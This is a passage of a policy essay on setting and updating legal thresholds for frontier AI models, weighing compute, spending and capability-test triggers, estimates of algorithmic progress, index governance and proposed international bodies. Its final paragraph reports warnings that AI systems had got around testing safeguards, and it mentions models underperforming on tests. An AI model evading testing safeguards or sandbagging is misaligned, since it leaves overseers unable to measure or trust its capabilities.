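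They expect this trigger to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators can also follow spending more easily than training methods.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. A more serious objection is that the law would not cover dangerous models from companies that spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they would still regulate the leading companies this way, but society would also need to invest heavily in defences.

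California and New York already combine both approaches through their revenue limits. A national body could go further, and Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The organisation would still need to define "frontier developer", and compute and spending are both obvious criteria.

### Capability tests as a trigger

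A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test for a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The law would apply whether the ability came from a huge training run, training on a more capable model's outputs, or long reasoning before the model answers, and the regulator wouldn't need an index of algorithmic progress.

But nobody can test a model before it exists. A low score may also mean only that the testers didn't know how to bring out the model's full abilities, or that its developer made it underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Not looking would be particularly damaging because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about AI risks.

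Testing every model would also be expensive. Transformer argues that it would burden start-ups with thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no risk, so regulators need a cheaper way to decide which models to test.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than training compute does. They defend compute only as a first filter, which has to work while a developer is still planning a model and has nothing to test and no users to count. They would allow some precautions to apply as soon as a model crossed the threshold, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

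They think Hooker's essay gives too little attention to this limited role. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describes the threshold as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny, and says it should come with a way to update it.

Regulators can know a model's training compute before training starts. This is a good reason to prefer compute to capability tests, but a weaker reason to prefer it to company spending, which regulators can also know in advance. The better argument against spending limits is that they are harder to define. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard for whether the cost of training a model includes salaries and experiments. A limit on all research spending would require even more of these choices.

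The compute threshold would still fail as a filter if many dangerous models fell below it, because the European Commission would have to find and designate each one itself.

### Whether capability has separated from compute

Erben and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers stop training larger base models and keep improving existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. They write that this "would invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but in 2025 they saw no signs of it.

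The study cites a chart of growing training compute as evidence. The chart shows that developers were still scaling up, but not how much capability they gained from it. Elsewhere, the study acknowledges that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

Mertens and colleagues provide a more direct test, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how each model's MMLU-Pro score depended on its training compute, its release period and its developer:

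ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here p is the share of correct answers after correcting for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can keep rising as p approaches 100 per cent. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

The best score rose from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress and the developers' own methods added another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than its compute and developer would predict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier.

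The paper's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4×10^27 operations, is doubtful. It is eight times Epoch's estimate for the later Grok 4, and the paper acknowledges that such outside estimates are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution from compute would fall to about 2.2, which is still most of the gain. Compute also remained the main factor when the paper excluded models whose figures came from the least certain source.

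This supports the 2025 judgement for conventional models at the frontier. But the study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data didn't record the compute they used while answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The best evidence from 2026 shows that capability had not completely separated from training compute by March 2025, but it provides little information about the reasoning models released since.

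Compute predicted performance much less well away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32 per cent of the variation in performance. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore perform as well as another trained with about 4×10^25. This is a serious problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability, but less so for one meant to identify the most advanced models.

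### Updating the replacements

A spending limit also becomes outdated. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year. At that rate, after three years a company could perform about 2.5 times as many operations under a fixed limit, even before any gain from better algorithms. A limit meant to hold computation constant would therefore need to be indexed to the price of computing rather than to consumer prices, which California's SB 1047 would have used.

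Cheaper computing matters less if the threshold is meant to identify the leading companies. But if AI budgets keep growing, a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies each year, and lawmakers who want to cover only the leaders will have to raise it.

Capability tests need new questions instead. The best MMLU-Pro score in Mertens and colleagues' data was already about 85 per cent in early 2025, which left little room to distinguish later models. When models saturate a test, officials need a harder one and have to decide which score on it matches the old trigger. Erben and colleagues suggest combining several tests into one score, which would make replacing any one of them less disruptive, though someone would still have to choose the tests.

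A test for one specific dangerous ability could keep the same pass mark even after every leading model had reached it. But as cheaper models gained that ability, the law would cover more of them, just as it would under a falling compute threshold.

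## Whether algorithmic progress can be measured well enough to drive a formula

The capability-constant formula needs a figure for g, the factor by which better algorithms cut the required training compute each year. Nobody can observe g directly. Researchers infer it from the training compute, test scores and release dates of past models, and leading developers often keep the training compute secret. Published estimates for language models range from less than 2 to about 60. (A frontier-relative formula avoids this problem, because it needs only the size of the largest run.)

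### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to score 50 per cent on a test took 10^24 operations to train, and two years later another developer's model reached the same score with 10^23. The compute required has fallen tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

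This is easy to follow, but only a few models set a new efficiency record at any one level, so an unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used about a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

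The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once. A simple version is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute brings, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data, which rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of:

g = e^(Δb / k)

This method uses much more of the data, but the result depends heavily on k. If researchers set k too low, they attribute too little of the improvement to compute and too much to algorithms. k is hard to estimate because compute and algorithms have improved together, and the developers with the most compute often have the best methods too.

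### How the level of performance changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how much the first method depends on the chosen accuracy level. They calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach various accuracy levels halved for models that classify images in ImageNet, a standard test. The last column converts their results to yearly factors.

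| Accuracy | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000 |

An early model could reach 60 per cent accuracy with somewhat more compute, so later algorithms get credit for a moderate saving. Early designs might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach 88 per cent, so any later model that reaches it appears to save an enormous amount. The method does produce the figure in the last row, but that figure is weak evidence of how fast the field was improving.

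The estimate also depends on the method. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Hernandez and Brown had earlier retrained 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to published results and got a halving time of nine months (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or 2.5x a year (1.4x to 8x).

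The dangerous abilities that most worry lawmakers are likely to be ones that only the newest models have. There are few models to compare at that level, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Measuring progress at an easier level would give a steadier estimate, but for a capability that might not concern anyone.

The rate can also differ between subjects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted the relationship to older models and checked it on newer ones. It still held well on four of six tests, which suggests g was close to 1 at the top of the range. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute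 kept rising. If a dangerous ability depends on such reasoning, an average over all six tests would understate how fast the threshold should fall.

### Estimates for language models

The figure of 3x a year in many policy discussions comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x reduction in compute each year (1.8x to 6.3x).

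The estimate is less secure than this interval suggests. Epoch AI's review, also by Ho, uses updated data and gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x. Ho also concedes that the paper treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. The paper also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the later improvements that produced reasoning models.

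Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress over a longer period by putting many tests on one scale. A single test is of limited use over such a period because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model, then used the equation above. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

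That figure depends on only 12 of the models. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same algorithms and data. They had enough information for only three such groups, all from Meta. The original LLaMA models gave a rate of 5x a year, Llama 2 gave 4x and Llama 3.1 gave 20x. Allowing for the uncertainty within each group, the range was 1x to 50x. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

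Other reasonable choices gave different estimates from the same scores. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave 2.7x a year, which probably understates progress. Including distilled models gave 5x. Following the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, gave 9x. Over three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 would fall to about 5×10^23 at the lowest rate and about 1.4×10^22 at the highest, a 37-fold difference.

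The highest estimates are for matching a capability that another model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least training compute needed to reach various scores on an index of widely used tests. The typical rate was 16x or 60x a year, depending on how the results for different scores are averaged. Rates varied enormously between score levels, with one at about 30,000x. After also considering earlier research, the author estimated 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

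Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, can make catching up faster than advancing the frontier. Recent models may also do well on popular tests partly because developers prepared for them, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer. These are good reasons to doubt that better algorithms alone account for a 60-fold improvement a year, but they matter less for a law that counts only training compute. If a developer can match last year's best model with a twentieth of the training operations, the threshold has to fall by the same factor to cover the new model, whether the saving came from a better algorithm or from distillation. So although MIRI's measure is noisier than the 2024 paper's, it is closer to what a formula needs to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability.

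### Shared progress and the best developer

A formula for the whole field must also specify whose progress counts. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a score from late 2024 with the methods that developers shared in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. That is about 3.5x a year, measured between the midpoints of the periods they compared. On a mathematics test, the total was 11x, or about 4.4x a year.

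The least compute used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell much faster. Over roughly two years, it fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 7x per year, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included, or about 90x per year.

A threshold indexed to the shared rate would miss models from the most efficient developers. One indexed to the 90x rate, which reflects a few unusual small models, would fall so fast that it would soon cover ordinary models with no special ability. The shared rate is a better basis for a general rule because it describes what most developers can do. A regulator would then need another way to cover the most efficient developers' models, such as the power to designate models individually.

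### Recent revisions

Later work has widened the disagreement about the rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), published that August, cites estimates from 3x to 60x. After three years, a government would cut a threshold of 10^25 to 1.25×10^24 if it used the lowest of these figures, or to about 4.6×10^19 if it used the highest.

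Some estimates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three apparently independent ones that all imply halving times of six to eight months: one for the compute needed to train a model, one for the price of using a model, and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of a given score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware, fell 3.2-fold a year, with a wide 90 per cent interval from 1.5x to 6.8x. But a model can become cheaper to use without becoming cheaper to train, so a regulator can't use the price estimate to decide how far to lower a training threshold.

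In Epoch AI's review, Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x, and says his answer might change from day to day. He doubts that the true rate can be determined from existing data, but thinks "several times per year" is a fair description. In late November 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, included no newer study of the overall rate.

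### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of a model at a time and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

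Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of language model common before transformers. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. A 2024 paper had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

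They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of prediction error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extended this pattern to 1.3×10^22 operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 1.3×10^22 operations |
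|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that save the same share at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The total gain is equivalent to 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3x a year.

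These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that modern scales are several orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments also didn't test better training data or anything invented after 2023. The exact multipliers could easily be wrong, but the experiments did show the growing advantage of transformers.

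Results from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible support the low rate at small scales. Contestants must reach a fixed prediction error on eight H100s with a model of about 124 million parameters, and they document every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates from these results that progress was about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2x with a rough allowance for better data. Some winning tricks probably work only in the contest, so even 1.6x may be too high for ordinary small models.

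If gains depend on scale, one rate of adjustment cannot be right for every threshold. Between 10^16 and 1.3×10^22 operations, the estimated gain grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. If future improvements followed the same pattern at much larger scales, which nobody has shown, a threshold of 10^26 would eventually have to fall by a factor 2.3 times as large as a threshold of 10^25 would. Each of the three limits in MIRI's draft treaty would then need its own rate, because a single average rate would lower the smallest limit too far and the largest not far enough.

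Regulators would need data from models near the threshold they wanted to adjust, and such data are scarce. Ho and colleagues considered whether algorithmic progress varied with scale but didn't have enough frontier models of different sizes to test this.

The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, each larger than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, because their advantage increases with size. They have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that reference is zero. A law that set its threshold in 2023 should therefore measure progress against the methods of 2023, because a rate from 2012 to 2023 includes the switch to transformers, which developers had already made by 2023.

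The table collects the main estimates. The yearly factors for the 2024 paper and for Mertens and colleagues are conversions from their published results.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 |
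| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around a judgement of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by developers of 809 models | 3.5 | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to 2023 scale | 2.1 | None |
| Gundlach | Contest with small models, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 2.2 with better data |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10 | 2–50 |

### What a wrong rate costs

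A formula with an imperfect rate is still useful if it works better than leaving the threshold unchanged. The following arithmetic is a simple illustration and does not come from any of these studies.

Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of g each year and the formula uses h. After t years, a threshold that started at T0 would have to fall to T0 / g^t to mark the same capability, so a frozen threshold is too high by a factor of g^t. The formula gives T0 / h^t, which is too low by a factor of (h/g)^t if h is larger than g, and too high by a factor of (g/h)^t if h is smaller.

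If the formula's rate, h, is above 1 but below the true rate, g, the formula brings the threshold closer to the right number than freezing it would. If h is too high, the formula is worse than freezing only when h/g is larger than g, or h is larger than g squared. If g is 3, for example, h would have to be above 9.

| Rate in the formula, if g is 3 | Error after one year | Error after three years |
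|---|---|---|
| None (frozen number) | 3 times too high | 27 times too high |
| 2 | 1.5 times too high | 3.4 times too high |
| 6 | 2 times too low | 8 times too low |
| 10 | 3.3 times too low | 37 times too low |
| 16 | 5.3 times too low | 152 times too low |

If the true figure were 3, a regulator who used 6 would still be much closer to it than one who did nothing. Using 10 would be slightly worse than doing nothing, and using 16 would be far worse.

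A regulator doesn't know g, but can calculate how large it must be for a formula to improve on a frozen number. A formula that uses h does so whenever g is greater than the square root of h. For a rate of 3, algorithms have to improve by at least 1.7x a year. The minimum is 2.4x for a rate of 6, 3.2x for 10 and 4x for 16. If one accepts the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, 2x, then any formula with a rate between 1 and 4 improves on a frozen number. If progress at the relevant scale were only 1.6x a year, as in the small-model contest, a 3x formula would do worse. After three years its threshold would be 6.6 times too low, while a frozen number would be 4.1 times too high.

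Even a cautious 3x formula would leave the threshold almost 17 times too high after one year if g turned out to be 50. A rate of 10 would limit the error after a year to a factor of five in either direction across Epoch AI's whole interval, but it would do worse than freezing the threshold if g were below 3.2. This arithmetic counts errors of the same factor in either direction as equally bad, but a threshold that is too low burdens developers of harmless models, while one that is too high misses dangerous models. Lawmakers who only want developers to file reports might therefore start with 3, while those who want to stop a catastrophe have a reason to accept a higher rate and the extra models it would cover.

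### The cost of delay

The same arithmetic applies to slow decisions. If the right threshold falls threefold each year and a new number takes six months to come into force, that number is 1.7 times too high on its first day, or 2.4 times too high if the right threshold falls sixfold each year. After three years without an update, a threefold annual fall leaves the threshold 27 times too high, like the frozen number in the table above. These figures assume the law is meant to hold capability constant, which is doubtful for the EU's threshold.

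A six-month procedure therefore does less damage than a seriously wrong rate. Suppose that g is 3, so the right threshold falls to a third of its value each year. Officials choose the right number once a year, but each number comes into force six months later and lasts for a year. By its last day, the threshold is 5.2 times too high. A formula that mistakenly used 6x would take almost two and a half years to make the threshold 5.2 times too low, and one that used 16x would take about a year.

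Officials who set the threshold by hand also need an estimate of g, and if it is wrong they will choose the wrong number. When a regulator acts regularly, re-estimating g matters more than choosing between a formula and a decision. Current estimates are so far apart that a formula should run for at most about a year without a new one. The choice between formula and decision matters more when the regulator would otherwise probably do nothing for years. Even a crude formula with a low rate would then probably be an improvement, provided algorithms had improved by more than the minimum above.

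When researchers revise their estimate of algorithmic progress, the regulator should correct the current threshold as well as the future rate. Suppose a formula has assumed 6x progress per year for three years, and researchers then conclude that the true rate was 3x. If the regulator only changes the rate from then on, the threshold will stay eight times too low. It should divide the original threshold by the total progress since the base year, using the new estimate, which may mean raising the current threshold. Repeating a biased method each year won't remove the bias, so a re-estimate also has to compare different methods.

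### Sudden advances

Even if an estimate of the average rate is correct, actual progress can differ from it for long periods. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress looks more like occasional large changes separated by smaller refinements than a smooth curve. Many estimates assume a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu did so because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

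Reasoning models show how a sudden advance can make a formula inaccurate. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. If a 3x formula had matched progress exactly until then, its threshold would have become about ten times too high for those abilities as the new method spread. If ordinary progress then continued at 3x, the right threshold would keep falling as fast as the formula's, so the gap would remain until someone made a separate correction.

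A higher average rate that allowed for such jumps would set the threshold too low between them. If all progress came in a single 27-fold jump every three years, the average would be 3x a year. Just before each jump, the formula would have lowered the threshold almost 27-fold even though algorithms had not improved since the last one.

A jump is also hard to recognise early. Improvements that depend on scale may look modest in small experiments, so their value may become clear only after a large training run. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting faster growth in capability. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in simulations of steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

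In real data, the same method found that capability had grown nearly twice as fast since about April 2024. It could not show how much of this acceleration came from better algorithms, because larger training runs also raise capability. A regulator could use the method to decide when to look more closely, but it is too unreliable to be used to lower a threshold automatically.

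## Who computes the index, and who checks it

Anyone can test a released model, but usually only its developer knows how much compute its training took. Erben and colleagues note that developers who do report the figure often don't explain how they arrived at it. Of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods by the time they wrote. The best algorithms are trade secrets, because a company that explained how it halved its compute would let its competitors do the same.

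Most public estimates therefore come from one private institute, Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning built their forecasts on its database, and its researchers led the 2024 paper that is the source of the 3x figure. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study with three others. Epoch AI is open about how uncertain its figures are, but an error in its database would affect much of the evidence a regulator might use to check an index.

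### What an index body would need to see

An index body would first need reliable compute figures. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both standard estimates, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's design. Officials would need the inputs to both estimates and the number format used at each stage. Developers guard the design details more closely than the hardware details. Some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead of a log for every chip.

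DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to allow this comparison. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 operations by the short formula. The company reported 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, that gives 1.9×10^24 to 5.8×10^24 operations, a range that includes the formula's estimate. But DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed. The range then becomes 3.8×10^24 to 1.2×10^25, and its upper end exceeds the EU's threshold. A comparison like this could expose a tenfold lie but probably not a twofold one. A twofold error in the compute figure for one record-setting model can turn a measured rate of 3x a year into 6x.

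The index body would also need to know why a model did well. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The developer might have undercounted its operations, trained the model on a stronger model's outputs, or found a better algorithm. An undercount calls for a correction and perhaps a fine, while a better algorithm should raise the index.

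Records of a developer's own experiments would help most. Two to six weeks before a large run, developers typically train smaller models to check their design and predict the result. If these experiments compared old and new methods, they would show how much compute the new methods saved, and at what scale. They are also among the records developers would least like to share.

Officials could run such comparisons themselves, and Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could set aside resources for this. At the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, 20 training runs of 10^22 operations each would cost about $280,000, and 20 runs of 10^24 would cost about $28 million. Officials could test only the methods they knew about, so their result would leave out any that the leading companies had kept secret.

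### How each party could distort the index

Erben and colleagues warn that every procedure they consider for updating the threshold is open to strategic disclosure, because each depends on information that developers control. Under continuous assessment, a developer could reveal a capability without deploying it, to trigger a change that hurts its competitors.

Under a capability-constant formula, a developer that wants a higher threshold has to make algorithmic progress look slow. One way is to keep an efficient method secret. If algorithms improve fourfold a year but the index shows threefold, a threshold of 10^25 will fall to 1.1×10^24 after two years instead of 6.3×10^23. Another way is to overstate the compute used for a strong model, which has little downside for the developer if the model is already far above the threshold. A third is to delay releasing an efficient model. If the index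 covers models released by 31 December, waiting until January keeps the model out of the calculation for a year.

An established company might instead want a low threshold that brings smaller rivals under the law. It could publish an unusually efficient small model and argue that the whole field could match that efficiency.

In a treaty, a leading state benefits from hiding an algorithmic advance, because the cap then falls too slowly and only its own researchers can take full advantage of the delay. A lagging state with few chips would prefer the cap to fall quickly. If its largest cluster can manage only 10^23 operations in a training run, reducing the cap from 10^24 to 2×10^23 wouldn't constrain it but would restrain everyone with more chips. It could exaggerate progress by understating the compute used to train a strong model, or by concealing that the model had learned from a rival's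 outputs.

The table shows how each tactic would move the threshold compared with honest data.

| Tactic | Capability-constant formula | Frontier-relative formula |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds or delays an efficient method | Too high | No direct effect |
| Developer overstates the compute of the largest run | Too high | Too high |
| Developer understates the compute of the largest run | Too low | Too low |
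| Leading state hides an algorithmic advance | Too high | No direct effect |
| Leading state hides the largest run | Depends on how efficient the run was | Too low |
| Lagging state exaggerates its efficiency | Too low | No direct effect |

The second column is for false figures about recent models. Overstating the compute of a base-year model would make later progress look faster, which would lower the threshold. The index body should therefore settle the base-year figures before anyone knows which error would help them.

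### Merger thresholds, consumer prices and LIBOR

American merger law has relied on an index for two decades with little controversy. Companies must notify the government before they complete deals above a certain threshold. In 2000, Congress set that threshold at $50 million and required yearly adjustments from 2005 in line with gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission announced thresholds of $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026. The threshold fell in 2010 and 2021, after the economy had shrunk.

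This works because a different agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, calculates national product for many other purposes, and no company planning a merger can noticeably change it. The law also measures growth from a fixed base year, which ended in September 2003, so an error in one year's adjustment doesn't carry over into the next. An index of algorithmic progress could also use a fixed base year, but it could not rely on similarly independent data, because the regulated companies hold most of the relevant records.

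The American consumer price index shows how much can depend on a technical correction. The Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission of five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to examine the index. In December 1996, the commission reported that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. More than half of the error came from new products and better quality, which are hard to measure. Because federal pensions and tax brackets rose with the index, the commission calculated that the error would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006 and $691 billion to the national debt by that year.

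Critics objected that the committee had chosen economists already known to think the index was too high. Congress did not legislate a correction, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics improved its own methods. In January 1999, for example, it introduced a new averaging formula that lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Leaving the method to statisticians was sensible, because legislators would have been choosing a number knowing how it would affect the budget. The same applies to algorithmic progress, where a wrong rate can do far more damage. A bias of 1.1 percentage points a year in the price index adds up to only about 12 per cent over a decade.

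LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, is the closest precedent for what could go wrong with an index based on developers' own reports. Every working day, a panel of banks submitted estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The British Bankers' Association's procedure discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on the result, and the banks held many of them. Traders asked colleagues to submit figures that would make their contracts more profitable, and during the financial crisis some banks submitted low figures to look healthier. British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million in June 2012. Discarding extreme figures did not prevent manipulation, because banks could collude and even one false submission could change which of the other estimates were averaged.

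In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, published 19 principles for benchmarks. They call for data from real transactions where possible, a published method, controls on conflicts of interest, a complaints procedure, audits, and five years of records. The last panel of banks submitting rates for dollar LIBOR stopped in June 2023, and most dollar contracts moved to a rate calculated from actual overnight loans.

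The closest equivalent in AI to a genuine transaction is a record of metered compute, such as a cloud company's log of how many chips a customer used and for how long. An index body should prefer such records to a developer's own total. They aren't fully independent, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and also own or invest in leading AI developers. Erben and colleagues add that regulators may need new legal powers to obtain these records.

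### Which body could do it

For a European index, the AI Office has the best access to frontier models. The EU gained the power to demand that access on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office's small team would have to divide its time between building an index and investigating incidents. The office is also part of the Commission, which France and Germany have lobbied over the threshold. The Scientific Panel could reduce the influence of lobbying by reviewing the index and publishing its opinion. The US and China wouldn't have to accept the result, because the EU's threshold applies only to models on the European market.

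National AI security institutes have more testing experience, but their access is less secure. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) notes that the British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements. A developer can therefore stop supplying records when the index changes to its disadvantage. The institutes also belong to governments that want their own AI companies to succeed. Their international network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. China isn't a member, so it would be unlikely to accept the network's figure as a treaty cap.

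A new international body could be more acceptable to rivals if they all helped run it. But Accascina points out that no multilateral body has technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work, or any arrangement for evaluating training runs. The new body's job would also be harder than building a shared scientific view of climate change. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, consider AI's effects harder to measure and more closely tied to national strategic interests.

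A private institute under contract could start soonest, and Epoch AI is the obvious candidate. It has the data, staff and published methods, but it can't compel anyone to give it records. Its funding would also need scrutiny. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024. An institute that depends on developers' money should not calculate a number that determines their legal duties. Another institute would also need to check Epoch AI's work, since Epoch AI produced much of the existing evidence.

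The EU would probably do best to divide the work. The AI Office would use its legal powers to collect the records, an outside institute would calculate the index, and the Scientific Panel would review it.

Rival states would need a different arrangement. In *Part III*, on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how countries that distrust each other could trust the same security hardware. One option is for two rival blocs to each make a processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the processors' outputs don't match. Other countries could then trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude.

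Two blocs could each calculate the index with the same method, but they would need a rule for disagreements. If they used the lower estimate, either bloc could stop the cap from tightening, and if they used the higher one, either could tighten it alone. If they used an average, either could shift the result by exaggerating. The geometric mean of 3x and 9x is 5.2x, but it would rise to 12.2x if the second bloc claimed 50x. The median of three estimates, the third from a body that both accept, is harder to manipulate. If the third estimate is 4x, the median is 4x whether the second bloc claims 9x or 50x.

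### The international bodies proposed in 2026

None of the main 2026 proposals for an international AI body included an index of algorithmic progress. The proposal with the most political support came from Finland and Norway on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) drew on warnings that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. It urged UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

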